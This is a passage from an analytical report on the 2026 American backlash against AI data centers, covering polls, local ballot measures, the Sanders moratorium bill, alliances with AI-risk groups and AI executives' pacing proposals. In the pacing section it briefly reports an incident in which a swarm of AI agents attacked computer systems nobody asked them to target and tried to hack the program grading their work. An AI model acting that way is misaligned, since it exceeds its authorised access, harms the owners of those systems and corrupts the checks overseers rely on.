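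The Annenberg Public Policy Center has better evidence that the two attitudes are separate. Of the 1,320 adult citizens it surveyed between June 16 and July 19, 2026, 61 percent opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49 percent in a survey that ended in March. Over the same months, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 percent.

Ohio polls show how much the wording matters. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll from Bowling Green State University in which 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. The university's own analysis, *BGSU Poll* (2026), has no such figure for October. It reports that 78 percent of 1,000 likely voters surveyed on September 1–10 favored a temporary ban "until more information can be gathered about their effects".

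In the same September poll, 75 percent opposed construction in their own community, 63 percent in Ohio, and 55 percent in the United States. So about a fifth of Ohio's voters would apparently oppose a data center in their own community but accept one elsewhere in the country. Since 78 percent favored a temporary ban, at least 23 percent wanted a pause without opposing construction nationally. Those voters may be satisfied once the government has studied the question.

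National support for a pause is lower. In a survey of 6,872 registered voters in May 2026, the consultancy Milltown Partners found 49 percent in favor of a temporary ban, according to Particle.news' *Half of Voters Support a Temporary Moratorium on New Data‑Center Construction*. Only 8 percent of opponents knew of a data center near their home. Sixty-seven percent cited higher energy bills, which even a data center 100 miles away can raise, so Particle.news is wrong to infer from the 8 percent figure that most opposition comes from a broader concern about AI.

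Party matters more when people are asked about building data centers nationally than locally. Gallup found that 63 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their own area. The Inquirer (2026), a Philadelphia newspaper, polled 760 likely Pennsylvania voters in August with the New York Times and Siena University. Six in ten did not want the United States to build AI data centers, but just over half of Republicans did.

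### The votes of November 3, 2026

On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and 40 of the results went against them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, sorted the measures by what they would do:

| Measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Passed |
| Ban large data centers, or all with narrow exceptions | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Passed |
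| Pause construction for six months | 3 | Maine | Passed |
| Apply zoning to unincorporated land | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Passed |
| Require voters' approval of certain projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Passed |
| Require financial guarantees from developers who seek tax incentives | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Passed |
| Express opposition, without legal force | 2 | Illinois | Passed |
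| Express support, without legal force | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Failed |
| Open particular land to data centers | 5 | Wilmington, Ohio (4); Boulder City, Nevada | Failed |
| Uphold terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio | Failed |
| Require extra review of some developments | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Failed |

Harwood was the only place where supporters of limits lost. Opponents of data centers had also won all six local votes held earlier in 2026. Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, will decide three more measures in December.

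Nine of the 40 results have no legal force. The 17 bans are the strongest of the other 31 because they do not expire. Several of the partial bans, including those in Defiance and Sunbury, Ohio, apply only to data centers that use more than 25 MW. A town with such a rule could still host a conventional data center but not a frontier AI campus, which needs many times as much power.

It is harder to say how much construction the votes stopped. Some votes responded to an actual proposal, while others took place before any developer arrived because residents had seen what happened to a neighboring town. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group that campaigns against the largest data centers, backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages. All of them passed, several with more than 70 percent of the vote. Measures usually get on the ballot where opponents are already organized, so these places are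 not a random sample of America. Ohio alone had 21 of the 41 measures, and it already had 125 local moratoria (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*).

The measures regulate buildings. Grove City's voters, for example, gained a say over any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A frontier AI campus would exceed those limits, but a large factory might too.

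### Alliances with AI-risk advocates and the populist right

There is little evidence that the environmental coalition works with AI-risk advocates. PauseAI, StopAI, ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that researches and lobbies on catastrophic risk, signed neither letter. None of them sits on the coalition's coordinating committee, and no shared staff or funding has come to light. The main link is Sanders, whom both camps regard as an ally. AI Now Institute works directly with local campaigners, but its main concern is corporate power. It co-hosted a workshop with MediaJustice and others on what towns should do after they pass a moratorium.

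The best-documented alliance is on the right. In January 2026, two staff members of the Center for AI Safety registered what became Humans First, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. The center helped set the group up and lent it money, which the group had not repaid by the summer. Transformer discloses that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also given the center more than $10.5 million.

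Humans First began as a nonpartisan group with a left wing and a right wing. At a meeting in a New York church hall in March, a former editor on Steve Bannon's show joined an organizer known for his work in the Sunrise Movement, a climate group that opposed Trump. A month later the group became purely conservative, chaired by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organize the rally before the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. Kremer said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that the original plan was "a great idea, but in reality, it just wasn't going to work" because the left and right organize and talk so differently.

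The group then took up data centers and called a national day of protest for July 18, with rallies in at least 13 places across five states. Its website listed the dangers as secrecy, water use, air pollution, national security, energy, land use and noise, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). A group that AI-risk advocates had helped create was recruiting mostly with neighbors' complaints. Kremer told Axios that the protests were against both the data centers and "the dangerous AI systems being built within them". In The New Republic's *IT’S A GOOD THING*, Kremer calls this the most important fight of our lifetime because the technology could wipe people out.

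Most of the protesters Transformer met in Kenilworth, New Jersey, knew little about Humans First beyond its name. More than 30 people had come in heavy rain and wildfire smoke to oppose a data center planned by the company CoreWeave. Renee Spaziani, a local organizer, learned only that day about Kremer's part in January 6, and said, "My focus is on opposing the data center." Some progressives had emailed her beforehand, worried about Humans First's politics.

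Supporters of faster AI development call Humans First an "astroturf" group, a front for wealthy donors posing as a popular movement. They point out that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, funded the Center for AI Safety through Coefficient Giving. Kremer replies that Humans First has taken no money from Moskovitz. Moskovitz's funding of the center does not explain the crowd in Kenilworth, where residents were already fighting the project. Their earlier opposition suggests that Humans First can lend its name to a local campaign without changing what the campaigners want.

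The Future of Life Institute has built a wider alliance around AI itself. In March 2026, it announced a statement of principles that conservative, progressive and civil-society groups had agreed on, with headings such as "Keeping Humans In Charge". Ben Cumming, its head of communications, told The Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing". The newspaper noted that these allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. The headings quoted in the article are about AI and the companies that make it, so signing the statement does not commit anyone to opposing data centers.

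Cooperation between left and right may not last. For now, 53 percent of conservative Republicans oppose a data center in their area, compared with 44 percent of moderate Republicans, in a survey that Teirstein and Yoder cite. But Beauchamp remembers that many Republicans also opposed fracking at first. After New York banned it in 2014, Beauchamp expected other states to follow. Instead, fossil-fuel lobbyists and Republican officials cast the campaign against fracking as an environmentalist attack on energy and working people, and only five states have a ban today.

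## Why some AI-risk advocates prefer to regulate AI directly

Some people who think AI could cause human extinction would rather regulate AI models than restrict data centers. They expect a construction halt to delay AI only slightly, and they worry that it will lose them allies they need for stronger laws. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the nonprofit Public Knowledge, compares the strategy to a trick shot in billiards, because the government would restrict buildings to limit the compute available for models. Purser would prefer that Congress regulate the models directly.

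### Objections to the Sanders plan

When Sanders announced the bill in March 2026, some people who share his fear of extinction objected that companies could keep training models in existing data centers. Companies might spend the money meant for new buildings on better research using the chips they already own, or on power plants that would be ready when construction resumed. Compute could then jump when the pause ended, and developers might suddenly have models that nobody had learned to control. AI-risk advocates call this an overhang. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a forum post that defends a pause against the policy writer Anton Leicht, argues that any overhang would matter little compared with the speedup from AI that does AI research without people. That may be true, but it is a weak argument for halting construction, because AI can do that research in existing data centers.

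Masley thinks local restrictions mostly hit data centers that serve users and miss the few campuses where companies train frontier models. AI would then become slower and more expensive for ordinary people while the models kept improving, so the public would have less first-hand experience of what they can do. Companies might also spread their computing across smaller buildings, which would make it harder for a government to see who is training what. These objections apply mainly to town and county measures, since the Sanders bill would stop both kinds of data center nationwide.

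Critics also expect Congress to repeal any pause quickly. AI companies, their investors, and officials who worry about China would lobby against it. On paper, though, repeal would be hard because it would take another act of Congress, which would face the same obstacles that make the bill unlikely to pass. An administration that disliked the pause could more easily enforce it weakly, and the bill sets no fines.

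Another complaint is that Sanders has no plan for the time a pause would gain. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, once had the same objection to all proposals to slow AI. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the models of 2023 were too weak to show how a dangerous AI might behave, so studying them would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two, spent on making models reliably do what people intend, could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei opposes a pause, but his reasoning gives people who want one an answer to the complaint, because researchers now have models worth studying, and those models would keep running during a construction halt.

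Critics object most strongly that the bill could do harm even if it fails. Many people will see a ban on building data centers as an environmental measure, and many AI-risk advocates think the environmental claims against data centers are weak. Opponents could then dismiss every later AI bill as left-wing environmentalism. Purser is less sure, writing that a moratorium led by progressives might make AI safety a "left" issue or might push Republicans to think harder about governing AI. She points out that Sanders's statement on Denver's moratorium began with land, water and electricity and mentioned AI safety last. She is right about the statement, but the bill's findings are almost all about AI.

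Masley also worries that environmental complaints strengthen the belief that AI is useless. It is hard to believe both that a chatbot's answer is a pointless waste of electricity and that it comes from a powerful and dangerous machine. Masley asks which candidate voters would consider tougher on AI, one who wants strict rules for models or one who wants to ban data centers. If they pick the second, a politician can pass a data-center moratorium and take credit for dealing with AI. Rules for frontier models may then seem like an unnecessary second AI law.

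Leicht objects to pauses in general. He thinks the present situation is better than it could have been, because several developers compete and democracies control the supply of advanced chips. In his view, a pause would scare off investors, but governments and companies would still want advanced AI, and some might pursue it by methods that are harder to monitor. *Contra Leicht* answers that a pause is meant to improve the situation, and that it doesn't matter who leads a race that ends in extinction. Much of this disagreement depends on how likely each side thinks extinction is.

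Some critics of moratoria have other concerns. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) recommends that officials use a pause to collect data, protect ratepayers and negotiate community benefits. Officials could do all of this without slowing AI. In the socialist magazine Jacobin, *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls a moratorium a strategic blunder for the left because it would probably concentrate wealth further. A shortage of compute would presumably favor the companies that already own it. Jacobin also published the opposite view in *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), which describes the local campaigns as the diverse working-class coalition that many on the left have always wanted.

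### A treaty, or tests before release

Many AI-risk advocates want an international agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose one in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while people kept access to today's safe applications. The two governments don't trust each other, so each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

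Supporters often compare such a treaty to the one against the spread of nuclear weapons, with inspectors monitoring the compute in data centers. The treaty would therefore depend on large training runs needing buildings that outsiders can find, which is also what attracts people to blocking construction. Purser doubts the comparison because nuclear weapons require rare materials, whereas data centers require mostly land, electricity, cooling and fiber, and only the best chips are easy to control. If she is right, inspectors would have to track chips as well as buildings.

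Because a treaty could take years, some advocates would start with domestic regulation. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests this approach, although the group's long-range plan puts international coordination first. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses more hope for domestic rules than for international ones, but not much for either.

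The most common proposal for a domestic rule is testing AI before release. Purser wants Congress to fund a stronger AI safety institute that could require evaluations of frontier models. She also wants whistleblower protections and strict controls on chip exports, without Sanders's labor and environmental conditions on them. Sanders also wants the government to review AI products before release. He and Purser disagree mainly about whether data-center construction should stop until Congress requires such reviews.

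### The pacing proposals

In 2026, people inside the AI companies began to propose limits on how fast the companies develop AI. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI development as a whole. They wrote that nobody has these tools yet, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone (quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

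The letter did not call for a slowdown now. One signer, quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, envisions a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague and suggested that the signers were mindful of the regulatory climate. The government had recently used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, so officials can evidently act on models directly.

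The heads of the four biggest AI companies followed on September 12, all endorsing a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei gave two reasons in his essay that month. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work.

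In a second essay on November 30, Amodei outlined a law for frontier developers. The main points, from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and the summary in Parekh (2026), in *AI*, are:

- Companies would assess the risks of each frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a training run as well as a release.
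- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees, much as examiners do in banks.
- Companies would wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.
- An agency would hold back models that reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards.

The waiting period is the most original of these proposals. If a company needs six months to develop its next model, a 90-day wait could lengthen that by up to half, though probably by less, since older models could still help with the work. The wait would therefore slow the cycle in which AI builds better AI, which a construction halt does not directly affect. But none of these proposals would limit how many data centers a company builds.

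Amodei seems to prefer regulating AI directly. According to Parekh, in September he was also considering a limit on the compute that companies use for research into stronger models. He now prefers limits based on capability, because they reward companies for making models safer. Such limits also suit a company that needs more compute. Amodei still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

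So far the companies have voluntarily adopted only mild versions of these rules. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, linked the gap between 14 days and 60 to pressure from investors. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and says the extra time freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. OpenAI's leaders published their own call for limits the same day, but Parekh notes that they proposed no role for government and no enforcement.

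The plan has had little support outside the companies. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit.

People who already believe that only a global pause is safe will not be satisfied either. Leicht favors disclosure first, then outside audits, then narrow measures for whatever risk remains. *Contra Leicht* asks what happens if an audit finds that a model is too dangerous. Amodei's plan at least covers this case, because the government could stop the training, but an agency might not do so to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

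### Has the campaign become partisan?

Critics in March 2026 expected the moratorium to become a left-wing cause, and at first some conservatives treated it as one. In April, the Patriot Post's *The Data Center Conundrum* called it the latest crusade of the "socialist" Sanders, joined by "fellow socialist" Ocasio-Cortez.

By August, Republican candidates were adopting the cause themselves. Elliott (2026), in *The GOP's Data Center Panic*, describes a series of reversals:

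- Governor Greg Abbott of Texas announced a pause on new data centers, nine months after he had called the state the "epicenter of AI development".
- Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for Senate in Michigan, called for a one-year moratorium after earlier supporting construction.
- Stacy Garrity, running for governor of Pennsylvania, backed a temporary moratorium. In January she had said the state should welcome more data centers.
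- Representative Byron Donalds of Florida mocked opponents and said no bans were coming. Weeks later he spent more than $2 million on an advertisement that promised to protect the state from data centers.

Republicans also used the issue to attack Democrats. In Wisconsin, the Republican nominee for governor called his opponent "Data Center David Crowley". In Ohio, the Senate Republicans' campaign arm warned in a memo that data centers were hurting Senator Jon Husted more than anything else in the race. President Trump, by contrast, said that communities that refuse data centers are making a mistake.

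All the sponsors of the House version of the Sanders bill are Democrats, but opposition to data centers more broadly did not become a Democratic cause. Brookings found in July that the bill had gained little support in Congress, especially among Republicans and among Democrats who fear falling behind China. Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, supports a moratorium in her own state, which shows how a politician can take up the popular part of the cause without supporting the federal bill.

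The critics' deeper fear was that the moratorium would discredit AI safety, and bipartisan anger at data centers doesn't fully resolve it. A Republican who opposes a data center because of electricity bills has not endorsed any view about extinction. But if the moratorium had discredited AI regulation, opponents of regulation would probably be citing it by now. Sacks instead attacked Amodei's plan as a favor to big companies, which is nearly the opposite of calling it left-wing environmentalism. One remark is weak evidence, but it came from the adviser whose reaction the critics had worried about.

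### Effects on bills that regulate AI itself

Congress had not passed a major law on frontier models by early December 2026, but it had not passed one before the data-center campaign either. A bipartisan House proposal in June would have written existing federal AI programs into law and overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that lawmakers were far from consensus and that Trump remained opposed to regulation.

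The elections improved the prospects for regulating AI directly. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) would prefer light rules but sees an appetite for "heavy-handed" AI regulation among new members of Congress. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. Both expect the president to be the main obstacle, as he was before anyone proposed a moratorium.

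It would be a mistake to credit the data-center campaign with this change. The companies called for limits in the same months, and Amodei attributed his call to what AI systems were doing, without mentioning opposition to data centers. In the Annenberg survey, opposition to local data centers rose sharply between March and July but demand for AI regulation did not change, which suggests that the backlash did little to either discredit such regulation or win support for it.

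Some evidence supports Masley's fear that politicians will settle for the easier gesture. The Republicans who changed sides over the summer mostly promised to restrict data centers. Ken Paxton of Texas was a partial exception, with a plan that would hold data centers responsible if AI harms children's safety. His plan would regulate what AI does, but it is odd because a data center's owner may have no control over the models running there.

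A state can regulate both AI models and data centers. New York passed a law on frontier models before it froze data-center permits, so its example does not show what happens when a moratorium comes first. San Francisco voters sent Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law on frontier AI, to Congress. *We Won A Battle In The Data Center War* (Lansing, 2026) counts him among the successes on a mixed night for candidates with Anthropic's financial support. San Francisco is not typical, but Wiener's win suggests that a candidate known for regulating models can still do well when data centers dominate the debate.

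### Bargaining power and a thinkable pause

Supporters of the Sanders strategy reply that a threat to construction gives lawmakers something to trade for rules on AI.

AI companies do not seem very worried by opposition to their data centers. Masley observes that they usually go elsewhere instead of fighting a hostile county, and that they spend only a small part of their revenue on countering the backlash. A commenter on the forum post *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool* expects companies to pay more for sites, and compares the strategy to using zoning law to make Elon Musk homeless. A national halt would be harder for companies to avoid by spending more, but it is also much less likely.

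Elected officials are easier to frighten. Donalds changed course within weeks, and a leaked memo shows that party strategists feared losing a Senate seat over the issue. AI-risk advocates could use that fear only if they could influence what officials asked for in return. An official who won lower bills or clean water for voters would have little reason to hold out for rules on AI.

This is close to Leicht's main objection. He agrees that a movement against AI will grow whatever AI-risk advocates do, but doubts that they can steer it well enough to get what they need. They might help make a pause popular, only for Congress to pass a version without controls on exports or on companies' private use of their own models. *Contra Leicht* calls this a very specific scenario, in which the advocates have just enough power to make the outcome worse but not enough to shape it. A commenter adds that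 the Sanders bill already includes export controls. But those controls would be easy to drop in negotiations, because most opponents of data centers never asked for them.

Another defense is that the moratorium makes people take the idea of a pause seriously. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a pause should be politically plausible even if Congress chooses something else. Sanders said in February that people had thought his proposal "radical, fringe and Luddite" a few months earlier, and cited Denver's moratorium as proof that they no longer did. But Denver's mayor was pausing construction over land and electricity, so the announcement made it more normal to stop data-center construction but may not have done the same for AI training.

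Leicht says a radical demand helps only if a moderate group is there to benefit from it. That condition is harder to doubt now than it was in the spring, because Amodei and others have since offered Congress a moderate plan. A 60-day wait looks modest next to a ban on all construction, so a senator who rejects the Sanders bill could support the wait as a compromise. If lawmakers began to describe the wait that way, it would be good evidence for the strategy.

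A reader who replied to Purser's Asterisk essay sees the Sanders bill as a way to build a coalition. People who join because they worry about water or jobs hear about the dangers of AI from someone who takes those worries seriously, and may listen. The reader cites the movement for more housing, in which developers, renters and socialists work together although some of them detest each other.

The June 2026 forum post *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* proposes a way to link the two causes. Its author does not think a data-center moratorium is good policy but would tolerate parts of one in return for a stake in it. The author imagines asking a relative who is a county commissioner to add to a data-center ban a clause forbidding companies to supply untested AI models in the county. A court might well strike the clause down, but the author mainly wants people to ask what an untested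 model is, and thinks even a failed ballot measure would put the question to many voters. One commenter objects that neighbors can win by getting a data center moved elsewhere, while someone who fears extinction gains nothing from the move and loses if the new location has weaker laws. The 41 local measures on the November ballot dealt with buildings, land and developers, so nobody yet knows how voters would treat a clause about models.

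## The case for continuing to build

The data-center industry, the Trump administration, most construction unions, some economists and members of Congress from both parties oppose a pause. Many of them accept that data centers need rules. Carlo Scissura, president of the construction association Building Congress, agrees in its *Statement on New York State Imposing a Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) that New York needs "guardrails" but calls a blanket moratorium "the wrong tool".

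Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, says the same of the Sanders bill in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Add Up* (2026). Omaar argues that lawmakers worried about AI safety would require model testing, and those worried about electricity bills would change how utilities divide their costs, but neither concern leads to a construction halt. Omaar also finds it odd that Sanders calls technology billionaires untrustworthy and then relies on their warnings. But people are usually more believable when they speak against their own interests, as AI executives do when they talk about extinction, since that invites regulation.

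### Growth, jobs and taxes

The Data Center Coalition, whose members build and operate data centers, is the industry's main trade group. Its president, Josh Levi, said in March 2026 that data centers "are not optional infrastructure", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026).

The coalition paid the accounting firm PwC to estimate what the industry contributes. PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026) credits the industry with $926.9 billion in 2024, about 3 percent of the American economy, along with 5.5 million jobs and $204.4 billion in taxes. Only about 1 million of those jobs are in the industry itself. The rest are at suppliers, such as builders and utilities, or at businesses where all these workers spend their pay.

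The figure of 1 million direct jobs depends on which jobs are counted. PwC's previous study counted about 604,000 for 2023, while the new one counts just over 1 million for the same year, using a wider definition that includes similar work at firms officially classed in other industries. Direct employment was then flat in 2024, and nearly four fifths of the growth in total jobs came from capital spending. Jobs that depend on capital spending would be the first lost in a sudden halt, which helps the industry's case, but they last only as long as companies keep building. PwC cautions that it measured activity the industry supports, not activity the industry newly created. Without data centers, many of the same electricians would be working on other projects, such as hospitals or factories.

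Some economists argue more broadly that moratoriums would reduce growth. Allison Schrager (2026), in *Expect more data center moratoriums*, expects this because they add "friction", meaning anything that slows or diverts economic activity. She accepts that some friction is useful, such as the checks banks make before they transfer money. But she thinks a state's control over data centers is "largely an illusion", because another state will build what the first one refuses. If she is right, a state moratorium costs that state money but has little effect on the national economy or the pace of AI development. Her argument is therefore much stronger against a national halt.

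Construction unions are already benefiting from the buildout. Data centers account for at least 40 percent of the hours that building-trades members work in the Columbus, Ohio, area, and at least half for one electricians' local around Washington, D.C., according to union officials quoted by Fortune (2026). "We've got an industry again," says Jason Parker, who leads Virginia's building-trades council, in E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. Union opposition has helped defeat bills to regulate data centers in Illinois and Pennsylvania.

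In September 2026, unions of electricians, plumbers, ironworkers and other trades joined OpenAI, SoftBank and the investment firm Blackstone in the American Infrastructure Alliance. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the alliance will campaign in seven states for standards that might prevent moratoria. The alliance's own poll found that 67 percent of Ohioans surveyed viewed data centers unfavorably and 18 percent favorably, but that opinion reversed when companies promised low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. A poll by an interested group deserves some suspicion, but this result fits other evidence that many opponents would accept a deal.

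Labor as a whole is divided. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that the Teamsters want limits on AI that replaces workers, especially drivers. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* reports that about half a dozen leaders of unions in the AFL-CIO, the largest American labor federation, stood with Sanders in April when he called for a moratorium. The AAUP rejects what it considers a false choice between union jobs and democratic control of technology. The Sanders bill would require union jobs at data centers built after the pause, but electricians would also need work during it. The building trades could also get labor standards through a separate Senate bill to protect workers on data-center projects, which their umbrella organization, NABTU (2026), endorsed in January.

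Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests that construction unions could use the public's anger to demand that AI companies adopt safety measures and protect jobs. An AI-risk advocate might do better to ask these unions for help with such demands than to ask them to give up the construction work.

Permanent jobs are a weaker argument for building, and the number per site is disputed. NetChoice, a technology trade group, writes in *New York’s Data Center Moratorium Would Shut Out the Communities* that a typical data center brings a $750 million investment, nearly 1,800 construction jobs and 300 permanent ones. Bommarito estimates that a large facility has 50 to 150 permanent staff. Even on NetChoice's figures, a company invests $2.5 million for each permanent job. The Data Center Coalition (2026) told Maryland legislators that every data-center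 job supports six more elsewhere, but the Maryland figures in the same letter, 7,780 direct jobs out of 40,560 in total, imply about four.

Tax revenue is a better reason for a town to want a data center, since a building full of expensive equipment can bring in a lot of property tax and needs few public services. Umatilla, Oregon, has more than 20 data-center projects operating or under development. In October 2026 its council declared a state of emergency because the governor had paused data-center permits statewide, according to Heatmap's *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026). The city manager said the pause put millions of dollars in revenue at risk, and staff warned that it could complicate a bond for a new police station. The declaration was partly a legal tactic, since staff also said the city's reserves were healthy. Oregon law lets a city declare an emergency over financial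 loss, and the resolution authorized the city manager to pursue a court challenge.

The national tax figure is less useful to a town because property taxes make up only about an eighth of PwC's $204.4 billion. Much of the rest is payroll, income and sales tax, including tax paid by suppliers and their workers.

PwC counts the taxes that governments collected, so its total already leaves out revenue lost to exemptions. The dispute is over whether companies would have built without the exemptions. A state loses revenue only when it exempts a data center that would have come anyway. The projected $3.3 billion cost of Texas's exemption is therefore the most that the state could gain by ending it, and the actual gain depends on how many companies would leave.

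The coalition also told Maryland legislators that a moratorium would send a "strong negative signal" to industry, even though the bill exempted projects that already had their permits. Supporters of slowing AI could agree that it would send that signal, since discouraging investment is part of their plan.

### What a delay to AI would cost

Slowing AI could also delay medical treatments, scientific discoveries and cheaper services. Donald Kimball, in an opinion piece, writes that for every concern about jobs or superintelligence "there are miracles for health care and entrepreneurship". He gives no estimate, but the loss could be large. Cancer kills roughly 10 million people a year worldwide. If more capable AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about a million more deaths. These deaths matter as much as any that a pause might prevent, but opponents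 of AI seldom mention them.

One reply is that a one-year construction halt would delay medical advances by less than a year. Researchers could still use today's models in existing data centers, and clinical trials would take years however quickly an AI proposed a drug. But those data centers also serve millions of users, which leaves less capacity for research, and a halt would worsen that shortage.

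AI-risk advocates reply, more basically, that a catastrophe would kill far more people than a delay. In a world of about 8 billion people, lowering the chance of extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point saves 800,000 lives on average, close to the million in the example above. Someone who thinks a year's delay would lower the risk by a whole percentage point should accept the delay, even if it postpones many cures, but anyone who thinks a halt would do nothing for safety, or would add to the danger by creating an overhang, should reject it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a construction halt makes AI safer, and much less about how much AI could improve medicine.

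Kimball also says a moratorium would not slow AI's development, because companies would make better hardware and run AI on other infrastructure, such as cell towers. If so, the case for a moratorium is weaker, but a moratorium would also delay few of the cures. Critics who argue that a halt would be futile therefore weaken their own claim that it would do great harm.

### Competition with China

Most opponents of a pause, in both parties, worry about China. Military forces can use AI to analyze intelligence, plan operations, and attack or defend computer networks, so a country with much better AI might gain an advantage that its rivals could not quickly match. The economic worry is that whoever has the best AI will sell it to the rest of the world and set the terms.

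President Trump wrote in August 2026 that China would exploit the movement against data centers, according to The National (2026). Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican in a competitive seat, told a House hearing that the country needs data centers to "beat communist China" but must build them responsibly (Davidson 2026, *Messaging on data centers is hard. This committee offers a safe space*).

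Kimball partly blames slow American approvals for the Chinese company Huawei's lead in selling 5G equipment, which gave China influence over the countries that bought it. He expects the same to happen with AI if the United States stops building.

The best reply is that the United States may be far enough ahead to accept some delay. Trump told an interviewer in August that it was ahead in AI "by a lot", according to Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026), and China has far less of the computing capacity that frontier AI needs. The Sanders bill's export ban might help preserve that lead, but a pause with no end date could still eliminate it.

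Someone who fears AI might still oppose halting construction now because it would waste the United States' lead over China. On this view, the lead gives American developers time to slow down when a model looks dangerous, but they can use that time only once, and nobody yet knows whether the next model will be the dangerous one. People who think developers may not recognize the dangerous model in time would rather start the delay early.

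### Banks, hospitals and other users

The coalition's Maryland letter also describes data centers as infrastructure for finance, manufacturing, cybersecurity and health care. A broad moratorium could block facilities that process card payments or store hospital records. The Maryland bill, for example, would have stopped state and local agencies from approving new data centers in general. Brookings, which is more sympathetic to local complaints, warns that overly broad permanent bans could threaten the digital economy.

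The Sanders bill would not cover most conventional data centers, but it would cover any where AI models run "at scale". That could arguably include the data centers of a bank that uses AI to check every payment for fraud, or of a cloud provider that rents servers to hospitals. The risk of covering conventional data centers grows as companies build AI into ordinary software.

A legislature could fix most of this by raising the size threshold. PwC describes hyperscale data centers, the largest class, as having at least 40 MW of capacity, twice the Sanders bill's threshold. A 100 MW threshold would spare most ordinary facilities and still cover any gigawatt campus. Companies could respond by spreading AI work across smaller sites, although that is awkward for training. Exempting banks and hospitals by name would be easier, but cloud companies serve them from the same buildings as their other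 customers.

Existing services such as banking would keep running during a pause, but new capacity would become scarcer and more expensive. A hospital might then have to compete for it with AI companies that can pay more.

### What the federal government has done

The Trump administration has mostly tried to speed construction. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to shorten environmental reviews for large data centers and to make federal land available for them. Brookings notes that the executive branch has put more effort into permitting and energy supply than into collecting data on the harms of data centers. Faster federal reviews do little for a developer who has lost a county zoning vote, which helps explain why federal land matters.

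The president has relied largely on persuasion to oppose local limits. On August 31, 2026, he wrote that communities would refuse data centers only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor", and warned that Americans would have themselves to blame "if we kill the Golden Goose" (Axios' *Let data reign* (2026)). His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "data centers don't use water", according to Davidson, which is false for the many that use it for cooling. Fortune (2026) reported that candidates in competitive races avoided the president's message. States could override local limits by law, but they are unlikely to do so for something so unpopular, according to Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026).

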